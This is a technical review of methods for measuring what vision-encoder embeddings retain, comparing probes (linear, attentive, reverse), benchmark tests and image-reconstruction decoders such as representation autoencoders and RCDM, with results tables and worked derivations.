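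Fine-tuned accuracy is also an imperfect measure of what a model learned in pretraining, since the same architecture reached 82.5% from random starting weights. As a compromise between linear probing and full fine-tuning, He and colleagues retrained only the last few blocks. Retraining one of the masked autoencoder's 24 blocks raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. MoCo v3, a contrastive method like SimCLR, had a higher linear score than the masked autoencoder but fell behind once one block was retrained, and was 2.6 points behind with four. The masked autoencoder also did better when both were fully fine-tuned for object detection on the COCO dataset, scoring 53.3 to MoCo v3's 49.3, so choosing between them by linear score would have meant starting from the worse model for that task.

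Another response is to improve the probe and leave the encoder frozen. *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) argues against averaging all the patches, because an ImageNet label describes only part of the picture. Its attentive probe learns which patches to emphasise. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) also uses an attentive probe, because its model doesn't learn a single vector for the whole image.

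*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) proposes a small version. Put the patch vectors in the columns of X. The probe learns M query vectors $u_j$, uses each to give every patch a weight, and forms a weighted sum:

$$a_j=\mathrm{softmax}(X^\top u_j),\qquad y_j=W_jXa_j$$

The weights $a_j$ add up to 1, and $W_j$ is a learned matrix. A linear classifier then takes all the $y_j$ together as input. The study compared this probe with the usual protocols on ImageNet. The four encoders below have the same architecture and learned from ImageNet images. DINO learned by matching crops, and the other three by filling in hidden patches.

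| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| BEiTv2 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| MAE | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| SimMIM | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |

DINO is 61 points ahead of SimMIM by nearest neighbours, 26 by linear probe and 13 by attentive probe. The two are about level after fine-tuning, though the fine-tuning figures come from the encoders' original papers, which used different set-ups. DiT, a diffusion model built to generate images, gained the most, going from 32.7% to 57.0%.

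An attentive probe is more powerful than a linear one, so it might do more of the recognising itself. Its higher accuracy seems to come from choosing among patches, which a fixed average doesn't allow, rather than from its size. On MAE, an attentive probe with just over 200,000 trainable parameters scored 70.3%, while the linear probe scored 67.7% with almost four times as many.

In medical imaging, the gap can determine whether a frozen encoder is usable. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) probed the SuPreM encoder for kidney abnormalities. The score was the chance that an abnormal case ranks above a normal one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best linear probe reached 0.605, and fine-tuning reached 0.840. The study concludes that linear classifiers cannot recover much of the useful signal from the frozen features. However, the probes used an average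 over the whole feature map, to which a small lesion contributes little, so an attentive probe might have closed some of the gap.

### Depth, surfaces and altered images

*Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Marks and Cheng, 2024) tested 22 self-supervised encoders on "mid-level" vision, which concerns the shape and layout of things but not their names. The eight tasks were separating objects from the background, estimating depth and surface orientation for single objects and for whole scenes, matching points across views of objects and of scenes, and judging which of two pictures is more like a third. All the encoders were trained on ImageNet images, which makes the comparison fairer than one between, say, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

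ImageNet accuracy predicted the other abilities to varying degrees. It accounted for 70% of the variation in how well encoders separated objects from the background, but much less of the variation in how well they estimated the surface orientation of scenes. Among seven contrastive methods, depth and surface estimates got worse as ImageNet accuracy improved by more than 10 points. These were published networks with different training recipes, so it's hard to say which difference was responsible.

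MaskFeat, an encoder trained to predict the edge directions in hidden patches, performs unevenly across tasks. Its ImageNet accuracy was modest, but it had the best scores in the study for scene surfaces (53.6%) and scene matching (27.9%). iBOT, here meaning an encoder trained with the patch loss of the same name, scored 52.0% and 20.0% on those tasks but did better on picture similarity, with 89.3% to MaskFeat's 75.7%.

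For depth, surfaces and object outlines, the team used a fairly large nonlinear decoder on four layers of each encoder, so much of the measured performance may come from the decoder rather than the encoder. In the supplementary material, they repeat the object-outline task with a linear probe and find the same trend and similar rankings, with ImageNet accuracy now explaining 57% of the variation. This eases the concern for outlines but doesn't resolve it for depth and surfaces, which had the more surprising results.

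Rashtchian and colleagues studied what embeddings retain about how an image has been altered. They applied 30 alterations to ImageNet photographs, including blur, noise, hue shifts, overlaid icons and painting styles, and trained a network with one hidden layer to name the alteration or report that there was none. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. In a harder version, the network sorted alterations into ten broad categories, which guessing would get right 10% of the time, and some of the test alterations had not appeared in training. The last two columns of the table below give the accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of noise and unfamiliar artistic styles.

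| Embedding | ImageNet class | Which of 31 | Unfamiliar noise | Unfamiliar style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 84.6 | 96.5 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| ALIGN | 84.2 | 96.7 | 85.7 | 69.6 |
| Trained on labels | 77.8 | 94.1 | 61.1 | 41.9 |
| SimCLR | 74.5 | 93.1 | 59.6 | 54.3 |
| MAE | 70.1 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 28.9 |

CLIP and ALIGN both learned from captioned images and have almost the same ImageNet scores. But CLIP is 17 points better on unfamiliar styles, and ALIGN is 9 points better on unfamiliar noise. MAE has the worst ImageNet score but is the best of the five at naming familiar alterations. SimCLR and MAE had the same architecture and the same 300 million training images, so their differences probably come from the training method.

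SimCLR is trained to ignore colour changes, and the probe mistook 45% of the images with one particular hue shift for unaltered ones. But SimCLR's augmentations also include blur, which the probe detected about as well from SimCLR as from the others. So the list of augmentations doesn't reliably show what the backbone has discarded. Rashtchian and colleagues also found that a single hidden layer could be used to name both the class and one of the 31 options. ImageNet accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points, so keeping information about alterations didn't interfere with recognising objects.

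### Different images with nearly the same embedding

All these tests start from a property someone chose. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) instead uses embeddings to find pairs of images that CLIP barely distinguishes. The team searched ImageNet and a second photo collection for pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. People then inspected the pairs, noted the differences, and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

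Human participants answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, but the vision-language models of the time did badly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly. Guessing achieves this 25% of the time, and all the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. The differences between the paired images fell into nine groups, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and written text.

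A second benchmark tested CLIP-style models directly on matching two images with two descriptions, using 15 pairs for each group. The model with the highest ImageNet accuracy, 84.4%, averaged only 34.8% across the groups here. Larger models and more training data helped with only two groups, colour and the state of an object. On orientation, no model matched more than 4 of the 15 pairs (26.7%).

*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that ImageNet accuracy is not a definitive indicator of these abilities. In the paper's results, however, ImageNet accuracy and the average score on the nine groups have a correlation of about 0.92 across the ten models. ImageNet accuracy ranked the models fairly well, but it didn't show how badly all of them did on the nine groups.

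The pairs show that CLIP's similarity scores, and the models built on CLIP at the time, missed distinctions that people make easily. The search selected CLIP's failures, so the scores don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. A cosine similarity of 0.95 also doesn't prove that the distinction is missing from the embedding. A small difference between two vectors can lie along a consistent direction, and a probe trained to find left-facing dogs might detect it.

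### Models that do worse than a probe on their own embeddings

In the opposite failure, which is also common, the embedding makes a distinction easy but the system built on it gets the answer wrong. Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025) studied this with visual puzzles in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*. In each puzzle, six pictures follow a rule, such as "a person is performing a jump on a motorcycle", and six do not. The model has to decide whether a thirteenth picture follows the rule.

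For comparison, they averaged the image embeddings of the six positive examples, did the same for the six negative ones, and assigned the thirteenth picture to the class whose average had the higher cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. They call the accuracy of this linear rule the linear separability ceiling. The name is a little misleading, because models can exceed it.

| Model (first puzzle set) | Model's own answers | Linear rule on its image embeddings |
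| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi 3.5 vision | 59.0 | 84.0 |
| Pixtral 12B | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 93.6 | 86.8 |

Guessing gives 50%, and people scored 91.0%. Phi's answers were 25 points less accurate than the linear rule, so its image embeddings were evidently good enough for it to do much better. Two other results support this. Grouping the pictures by category at the end of the prompt raised Phi's accuracy to 79.4%. Training a few extra input vectors placed after the prompt, which cannot change the image embeddings, raised it to 94.2%. On a second set, about people interacting with objects, the extra vectors raised Phi's accuracy only from 52.1% to 63.2%, still below the linear rule's 71.9%. Training small changes to the model's weights raised it to 78.6%.

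Vompa and colleagues report that most of the eight models they tested had an "alignment gap", meaning that the model did not do significantly better than the linear rule. The term therefore also covers ties, and not all of these models are as far behind as Phi. The strongest model in the table was well above the rule. A probe score on an image encoder is a poor predictor of how well a larger system will perform with it, since the system may do better or worse than the score suggests.

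### Reverse probing

The probe in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reversed Probing* works in reverse, as reverse R² does. It predicts the embedding's structure from labelled concepts, rather than the concepts from the embedding.

1. Group the embeddings of many images into clusters, so that each image has a cluster number C.
2. List the labelled concepts Y that apply to each image, such as "red" or "apple".
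3. Train a linear classifier to predict C from Y.
4. Compare its average log loss L with the entropy H(C), the uncertainty about the cluster before anyone looks at the concepts.

The difference is a lower bound on the information that the concepts and clusters share:

$$I(Y;C)\ge H(C)-L$$

Reverse R² requires the embedding's numbers to be a linear function of the properties, whereas clusters only need to be predictable from them. In the four-image example, encoder C had a reverse R² of zero from shape, yet shape explains half of its cluster entropy. Its four codes form four clusters, so the cluster entropy H(C) is 2 bits. Knowing the shape narrows four clusters to two, which explains 1 bit, and knowing the colour as well explains both bits.

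Reverse probing can also detect that an encoder represents a combination of concepts. If red apples have their own cluster, adding "red apple" to the list of concepts can improve the prediction beyond what "red" and "apple" achieve separately. Reverse probing ranks self-supervised encoders differently than linear probes do, but the result depends on the list of concepts. A cluster of photographs taken at dusk looks unexplained if nobody has labelled the time of day. The paper extends its list by using trained classifiers to label large datasets, which saves labour but adds only concepts that some classifier has already learned.

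### How far a larger battery of tests can go

Running more tests helps. A single pixel-labelling test would have exposed the decline in DINOv3's patch features, and a style test separates CLIP from ALIGN. When the intended use of an encoder is known, testing it on that task is better than relying on any general score.

A battery of tests is much weaker as a description of everything an embedding contains. Even perfect scores on a hundred unrelated tests, each with as many classes as ImageNet, would account for only 997 of the 65,536 bits in DINOv3's summary vector. Many of those bits may carry nothing useful, but we can't identify them with any list of tests. The list would also have to include combinations of properties, because an encoder may represent some pairs in ways that tests of the single properties don't reveal, and 30 properties form 435 pairs.

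Tests without human labels only partly remove this limit. Weng and colleagues needed no annotations, but they had to choose which pixel statistics to measure. The search for confusing CLIP pairs came closer to finding unexpected gaps, but it used DINOv2 to identify which images were different, so it would miss any pair that both encoders confuse. A battery of tests also can't detect a property that nobody thought to include, such as a watermark in the corner or the particular photograph an encoder saw in training. Decoding the embedding back into an image doesn't require choosing properties in advance, and researchers can then compare the quality of the reconstruction with the probe's accuracy.

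## Regression decoders: how much of the image can be rebuilt

A regression decoder is a network trained to turn an embedding into a single image that is as close to the original as possible on average. It is in effect a probe that predicts every pixel, so researchers don't have to choose in advance whether to test for colour, pose or background. The encoder stays frozen, as it does for a linear probe. Everything in the decoded image comes from either the embedding or the decoder's prior, which is what the decoder has learned about images in general.

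### Two ways to invert a network

The first inversions of modern deep networks used a search, not a trained decoder. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's output matched a stored output $\Phi_0$:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\ \|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2+\lambda R(x)$$

Here Φ(x) is the output for image x at a chosen layer. R(x) is a crude, hand-made prior that penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

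They tried this on a copy of AlexNet. To score a result, they divided the remaining mismatch between the two outputs by the typical distance between the outputs for different photographs. At the last layer, which has 1,000 numbers, the mismatch averaged 8.5%. The search could produce several visibly different pictures from one stored output, some with multiple copies of a flamingo at various positions and sizes, and AlexNet gave nearly the same output for all of them. When they cut the weight on smoothness to a hundredth of its value, the mismatch fell to 5.3%, but the pictures barely resembled photographs. Matching the output is therefore not enough to recover the original, and the result depends heavily on the prior.

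Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from the outputs of a frozen encoder, minimising the squared difference between each reconstruction and the original. Training took a long time, but each inversion then took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

The search produced fairly sharp pictures from AlexNet's upper layers, but with the wrong colours and positions. The trained decoder's pictures from the same layers were blurred, but had the right colours and roughly the right positions. The upper layers must have held information about colour and position that the search didn't recover, so a bad reconstruction, like a low probe score, doesn't prove that information is absent.

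### Why squared error produces blur

Suppose that many photographs x share the embedding z, and that the decoder has to output a single image f(z) for all of them. Let m(z) be their pixel-by-pixel average, with common photographs counting for more than rare ones. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-f(z)\|^2\mid z\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-m(z)\|^2\mid z\big]+\|m(z)-f(z)\|^2$$

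Expanding the square also gives a cross term, $2\,(m(z)-f(z))\cdot\mathbb{E}[x-m(z)\mid z]$, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The decoder doesn't affect the first part, and the second part reaches its minimum of zero when f(z) = m(z). The best possible decoder under squared error therefore outputs the average of all images compatible with the embedding.

In the four-image example, encoder A outputs only the shape, so "circle" could stand for a red circle, with colour values (1, 0, 0), or a blue one, with (0, 0, 1). A decoder minimises its expected squared error by outputting the average, (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is a purple circle that is not among the four images. Its squared error is 0.5 per circle pixel. A decoder that picked red or blue at random would have an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. In general, drawing one compatible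 image at random gives exactly twice the expected squared error of the average. Training with squared error therefore favours a blurred compromise over a sharp, plausible image. A sufficiently flexible decoder can rebuild all four images perfectly from the output of either encoder B or encoder C, even though a linear probe could not read the shape from C.

The purple circle also doesn't show what the alternatives were. That is one reason to use decoders that can generate several images for one embedding, such as the density models in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018).

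In photographs, averaging blurs edges whose position is uncertain and turns uncertain colours grey. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed the effect on colour using HOG, a hand-designed descriptor that records edge directions. They computed HOG from black-and-white versions of photographs, so it contained no colour information, and trained a decoder to output the colour originals. The decoder usually coloured grass, trees, sea and sky correctly, but it left some areas grey, including people, and occasionally chose a wrong colour. Green grass in a reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the embedding records green.

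Hardly any two photographs have exactly the same embedding, so with a real encoder, an ideal decoder could often return the photograph itself rather than an average. A real decoder averages over photographs with *similar* embeddings, and how similar depends on the decoder's size, its training images and how long it was trained. The measured error is the sum of both parts of the equation, the first due to the encoder and the second to the decoder, so blur gives an upper limit on what the encoder has lost. Dosovitskiy and Brox instead interpret the amount of blur as the encoder's degree of invariance.

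### What AlexNet's last layers retained

Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals. The error roughly doubled at the next layer, which is the first to combine information from the whole image without a spatial grid. The decoder could still recover colours and the rough placement of large objects from the network's final 1,000 class scores.

Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple green and blue, then decoded all three versions from AlexNet's class scores. The decoder returned the right colour each time. They then decoded each picture again, first from only its five highest scores and then from all the others. The reconstruction depended mostly on the scores outside the top five. Top-1 accuracy uses only the highest score, so on AlexNet it ignored the scores that contained most of the recoverable picture.

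Some of the blur would occur with any network of this size and design. To estimate how much, they trained autoencoders with the same architecture, letting AlexNet's weights change to improve reconstruction. These rebuilt images much more accurately from the upper layers, and almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. The difference in error between the two kinds of decoder estimates how much AlexNet lost because it had learned to classify. Without such a comparison, a reconstruction error is hard to interpret, since a poor picture could be due to an embedding with few dimensions.

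The first layer without a grid has 4,096 numbers, many of them zero. Replacing all the non-zero ones with a single constant hardly changed the reconstructions, so the decoder could recover almost as much from 4,096 bits recording which numbers were zero.

### SigLIP and SigLIP 2

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to vision transformers. They trained decoders with squared error on 115,000 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO. Each decoder received the full grid of patch vectors from a frozen encoder's last layer. For a 224 by 224 image, a typical grid has 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the image has colour values, so the length of the representation doesn't force the decoder to lose detail.

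The main comparison was between SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with captions. SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions, to reproduce its own outputs from other views of an image, and to predict hidden parts of an image. Reconstructions from SigLIP 2 were closer to the originals than those from SigLIP at all four input resolutions, from 224 to 512 pixels.

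Allakhverdov and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine similarity between CLIP or SigLIP 2 embeddings of the original and the reconstruction, not by pixel error. SigLIP 2 might be biased toward its own reconstructions, but CLIP gave the same ranking. The p-values were below 0.01 in every comparison, so the advantage was consistent, though not necessarily large. Both models can also miss visible differences. The search for confusing pairs showed that CLIP similarity can exceed 0.95 for images that people easily distinguish, so a reconstructed dog facing the wrong way might lower the score very little.

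The paper attributes the advantage to SigLIP 2's image-based training tasks. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each task, and one of them, captioning, involves text. The training data also differed, since SigLIP learned from the English part of the WebLI collection and SigLIP 2 from a multilingual part. The experiment is good evidence that SigLIP 2 retains more of the image in a form this decoder can use, but weaker evidence of why.

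The broader ranking is even harder to interpret. It includes five CLIP-style encoders, DINOv2, two versions of InternViT, and SAM, which was built to outline objects. Encoders with larger inputs tended to give better reconstructions. The paper's examples are InternViT at 448 pixels, SigLIP 2 at 512 and SAM at 1,024, whereas all the CLIP-style encoders took 224-pixel inputs. SAM outputs about 3.1 million numbers per image, more than three times the number of colour values in a typical COCO photograph of 640 by 480 pixels. The paper's other explanation is training objectives based on images, but InternViT did well after learning from captions, alignment with a language model and distillation. A fair comparison of training objectives would have to keep the resolution fixed.

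### Swapping colours inside the embedding

Allakhverdov and colleagues also edited embeddings directly to swap red and blue, then used their decoder to see the effect.

1. Encode 1,024 photographs, and encode a copy of each with its red and blue channels exchanged.
2. Find the 768 by 768 matrix Q that best maps the patch vectors of the originals onto those of the copies. Q has to preserve lengths and angles, and applying it twice has to restore the original vector, just as swapping the channels twice restores the image.
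3. Encode a new photograph, multiply every patch vector by Q, and decode the result.

In symbols, the two conditions are $Q^\top Q=I$ and $QQ=I$. Together they make Q leave some directions of the embedding unchanged and reverse all the others. The paper calls this a rotation, although "reflection" would be more precise. A linear map fitted without either condition behaved in nearly the same way.

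The decoded pictures looked almost identical to those decoded from photographs with swapped channels. Their unnatural colours had to come from the embedding rather than the decoder's prior. The decoder had learned from ordinary photographs, in which faces are not blue and skies are not orange, so its prior would have pulled the pictures towards natural colours.

Another linear map dimmed the blue channel by 10%, and applying it twelve times nearly removed the blue. A third map turned embeddings of black-and-white photographs into embeddings of colour photographs. It worked well on skin, grass, trees and sky, which have predictable colours. The colour can't have come from the black-and-white photograph, so the map must have learned typical colours from its training pairs, as the HOG decoder did.

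An encoder could pass the colour-swap test by preserving structure already present in its input. If the patch vectors were raw pixels, exchanging the channels would also be a linear map that preserves lengths and undoes itself. The result therefore doesn't show that training gave the encoder a special understanding of colour. Running the same experiment with random weights would show how much training contributed.

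### Representation autoencoders

Decoders trained with squared error produce images that are too blurry for image generation. Dosovitskiy and Brox's follow-up, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), attributed the blur to averaging and added an adversarial loss. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, and the decoder's loss falls when the discriminator mistakes its reconstructions for photographs. Blur is easy to detect, so the decoder learns to produce sharp detail.

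In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied a modern version of this method to frozen encoders. Many researchers had assumed that encoders trained for recognition keep too little detail for faithful reconstruction. The team trained a decoder to minimise the sum of three losses: absolute pixel differences between the original and the reconstruction, differences between the two images' features in a trained classifier (LPIPS), and an adversarial loss. They compared it with SD-VAE, an autoencoder that compresses images for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

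| Encoder | Numbers per image | rFID (lower is better) | Linear-probe accuracy, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAE | 196,608 | 0.16 | 68.0 |
| DINOv2 | 196,608 | 0.49 | 84.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 196,608 | 0.53 | 79.1 |
| SD-VAE | 4,096 | 0.62 | 8.0 |

All three recognition encoders beat SD-VAE at reconstruction, though their representations contain 48 times as many numbers. SD-VAE also has the lowest probe accuracy. MAE is clearly the best at reconstruction, as one might expect from its training to fill in missing pixels, but its probe accuracy is 16.5 points lower than DINOv2's.

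Some differences in rFID between encoders are smaller than the effect of changing the decoder. DINOv2's score went from 0.58 with a small decoder to 0.49 with a large one, a bigger change than the 0.04 gap between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. Using a smaller or larger version of the DINOv2 encoder made the score slightly worse.

### Why a low rFID does not mean faithful images

rFID compares two sets of images: all the originals and all the reconstructions. It passes both through a classifier called Inception and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features for each set:

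$$\mathrm{rFID}=\|\mu-\hat\mu\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma+\hat\Sigma-2\big(\Sigma\hat\Sigma\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The symbols with hats refer to the reconstructions. The formula does not depend on which reconstruction belongs to which original. If a decoder always returned the next photograph in the test set, and returned the first photograph for the last one, every reconstruction would be wrong, but the two sets would be identical and the rFID would be zero, a perfect score.

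Two of the three losses used to train Zheng and colleagues' decoder penalize this, because they compare each reconstruction with its own original. The decoder can still get fine details wrong. If an embedding encodes that there is fur but not where the individual hairs lie, the adversarial loss pushes the decoder to draw sharp hairs somewhere. These hairs pass the discriminator and improve the rFID, but they may not match the animal in the photograph. A sharp reconstruction is therefore weaker evidence about the embedding than it looks, whereas blur at least shows where the decoder was uncertain.

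Unlike rFID, PSNR compares each image with its original. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is $10\log_{10}(1/\mathrm{MSE})$ decibels, where MSE is the mean squared error, so each increase of 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) reports both scores for a DINOv2 decoder similar to the one above. Its rFID was 0.52, better than SD-VAE's 0.62 in the table, but its PSNR was only 19.5 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 27 on the 0 to 255 colour scale. The reconstructions as a set closely matched the originals in their Inception statistics, even though individual pixels had large errors.

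### Decoding several layers

The decoders above receive only the encoder's last layer. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the outputs of the last k layers. The sum has the same number of values as one layer, and the encoder stays frozen. For a 24-layer version of DINOv3, going from one layer to 23 improved the rFID from 0.60 to 0.18 and the PSNR from 18.9 to 27.0 dB, which means the squared error fell by a factor of more than six. Linear-probe accuracy barely changed, from 85.4% to 85.2%.

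Two representations from the same encoder can therefore have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but differ greatly in how much of the image a decoder recovers. The earlier layers still contained fine detail that software reading only the last layer missed, so a poor reconstruction from the last layer doesn't show that the whole encoder lost that detail.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, estimated how much each layer contributes by measuring the average gain in PSNR from adding it to random groups of the others. The five earliest of the 23 layers contributed most. Simply leaving out one layer and decoding the rest would have been misleading, because much of the apparent damage comes from giving the standard decoder an unfamiliar kind of input. Removing a single early layer lowered PSNR by up to 3 dB with the standard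 decoder (a 3 dB drop doubles the squared error), but by less than 0.5 dB with a decoder trained on averages of random subsets of layers.

The two decoders also show that reconstruction scores can conflict. Both rows below use the same frozen encoder and, at test time, the same average of all 23 layers. SSIM measures the structural similarity between two images.

| Decoder's training input | PSNR, dB (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | rFID (lower is better) |
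| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all layers | 27.04 | 0.806 | 0.091 | 0.18 |
| Averages of random subsets | 27.52 | 0.826 | 0.088 | 0.42 |

The second decoder is better on all three scores that compare an image with its own original, but its rFID is more than twice as high. Someone who looked only at rFID would choose the less faithful decoder. Both rows use the same representation, so none of these differences is evidence about the encoder.

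### Decoding register tokens

Recent vision transformers also output a few register tokens, which are extra vectors that don't belong to any patch. Researchers added them because large encoders were storing information about the whole image in some of the patch vectors. Most decoders don't use them. Drexlin and colleagues trained one decoder on DINOv2's four registers alone, 3,072 numbers in total. It recovered some of the colours and textures, such as those of grass and clouds, but lost most objects and the layout of the scene.

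Giving a decoder the registers in addition to all the patches brought a modest improvement.

| Encoder | Decoder input | rFID | PSNR, dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | Patches | 0.521 | 19.49 |
| DINOv2 | Patches and registers | 0.472 | 19.73 |
| DINOv3 | Patches | 0.467 | 20.30 |
| DINOv3 | Patches and registers | 0.442 | 20.54 |

These are averages over three training runs. For each encoder, every run with registers had a lower rFID than every run without them. In a separate experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, 43% of the reduction in squared error came from getting the image's average colour right, and the rest came from reproducing variation within the image.

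To check that the decoder was using the registers, Drexlin and colleagues altered the colours of a photograph, encoded it, and combined its registers with the patches of the unaltered version. The average colour of the decoded picture shifted towards that of the altered photograph. A probe can't replace this kind of intervention, but the intervention shows only what the decoder uses. The patches may also contain the colour information and, as Drexlin and colleagues acknowledge, the registers may just make it easier to read.

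Their probes show that a representation can contain information that a probe reads poorly. A linear probe on the averaged patches predicted the image's average colour with an R² of 0.735. In another experiment, with different splits of the data, a probe that received all the patches scored only 0.573, even though the average is a linear function of the patches. The second probe evidently did worse because it had many more inputs and limited training data.

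### Pixel variance and recognition

A decoder can score well and still miss what matters for recognition, because squared error gives the most weight to whatever varies most across pixels. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) make the strongest case for this in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They ranked the principal components of the images in TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, by how much of the pixel variance each explains. They then removed some components from every image and trained and tested a classifier on what was left.

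With the leading components, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, the classifier reached 45% accuracy. With the trailing ones, which explain 20%, it reached 55%. (The variance percentages add up to more than 100 because the two groups overlap.) A decoder that recovered only the leading components would leave 10% of the variance unexplained, yet its pictures would be less useful for recognition than the faint edges and textures in the trailing ones. The leading components are still quite useful, since guessing among 200 classes would be right 0.5% of the time.

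For a linear autoencoder, the weighting is explicit. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the images along component k, and $a_k^2$ the share of that component that the embedding preserves. The reconstruction error is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,(1-a_k^2)$$

The variances fall steeply in natural images. If the kth component's variance were proportional to 1/k², which is within the range usually measured, the first ten components would account for 94% of the total. A reconstruction could lack all of the thousands of remaining components, and its error would still look small.

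Small objects raise the same problem. Suppose a decoder rebuilds a 256 by 256 photograph perfectly, except that it erases a 20 by 20 pixel object, with an error of half the brightness range at each of those pixels. The mean squared error is 0.25 × 400 / 65,536, or about 0.0015, which gives a PSNR of 28.2 dB. This is higher than the 27.0 dB that Singh and colleagues achieved with 23 layers, even though the erased object could be the only bird in the picture.

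Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes. Within a pair, one learned only to reconstruct, while the other also learned to predict the class from its embedding. The reconstruction errors were the same on training and test images, but classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Ghandikota, in *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, extended this to 586 training runs and found that probe accuracy varied by 55 to 65 percentage points among networks with nearly the same pixel error. The range is so wide partly because the runs deliberately mixed in a signal that either encouraged or discouraged class information. Ordinary training runs would probably differ less. Still, both experiments show that we can't judge from pixel error alone how well an embedding supports recognition.

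The objection is weaker for some kinds of images. When Balestriero and LeCun used images without backgrounds, the components that explained the most variance were also good for classification. This overlap shrank with complex backgrounds, higher resolution and more classes. They also ran their projection test on the images themselves, not on the outputs of a trained encoder. We know from its probe score that DINOv2 preserves much class information, whatever its reconstructions look like.

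Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders learn the leading components first and the trailing ones much more slowly. A decoder trained on a frozen encoder probably learns them in a similar order, since it minimises the same error. If training stops too early, the decoder's pictures will lack the fine detail that recognition depends on, even when the embedding contains it.

A more direct test is to check what someone can still recognise in the reconstruction. SD-VAE has a linear probe accuracy of only 8.0%, but its reconstructions are good enough for a leading image generator, so an ordinary classifier applied to them should be able to name many of the objects the probe missed. If so, SD-VAE's 4,096 numbers contain the class in a form that a linear classifier can't read, as with shape in encoder C. The test can also reveal the opposite failure, where a reconstruction has almost the same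 PSNR after a bird is erased, but a classifier can no longer name the bird.

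## Generative decoders: many images from one embedding

A generative decoder draws each image at random from p(x | h), the distribution of images x that share the embedding h. Given encoder A's code for a circle, it returns a red circle on some runs and a blue circle on others, whereas a regression decoder returns a purple circle, the average of the two. In 2021, Bordes and colleagues built a generative decoder for self-supervised encoders called the representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM). Other researchers have since used it to look for memorised training photographs.

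Their rule is that the embedding encodes whatever stays the same across samples and not what varies. Given encoder A's embedding of a red circle, the decoder produces only circles, about half of them red, so A encodes shape but not colour. With encoder B or C, every sample is a red circle, so both encode shape and colour. This is correct even for C, where a linear probe for shape stays at chance. The rule also doesn't require anyone to think of testing for colour. But it assumes that the constant features come from the embedding and not from the decoder's prior.

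It also needs enough samples. The chance that n samples from encoder A all have the same colour is $2^{1-n}$, which is 25% for three samples and 1.6% for seven. Variation in a property is harder to detect when the embedding partly determines that property. If 90% of the images compatible with an embedding have a green background, all seven samples will have a green background 48% of the time.

### How RCDM turns an embedding into images

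RCDM is a modified version of an existing diffusion model. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a training image x and compute its embedding h with the frozen encoder.
2. Pick a random noise level t and mix the image with Gaussian noise ε, giving $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$. The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 1 for an almost clean image and near 0 for almost pure noise.
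3. Have the network predict the noise from $x_t$, t and h, and adjust its weights to reduce $\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,h)-\varepsilon\|^2$.

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

The loss is a squared error, so the network still predicts an average, as a regression decoder does, but only over images compatible with both the embedding and the current noisy picture. At the start, the noisy picture rules out almost no images, and the best guess for encoder A's circle is purple. Once the picture happens to contain slightly more red than blue, a red circle is more likely to be the original, and the following steps strengthen the red until no blue is left.

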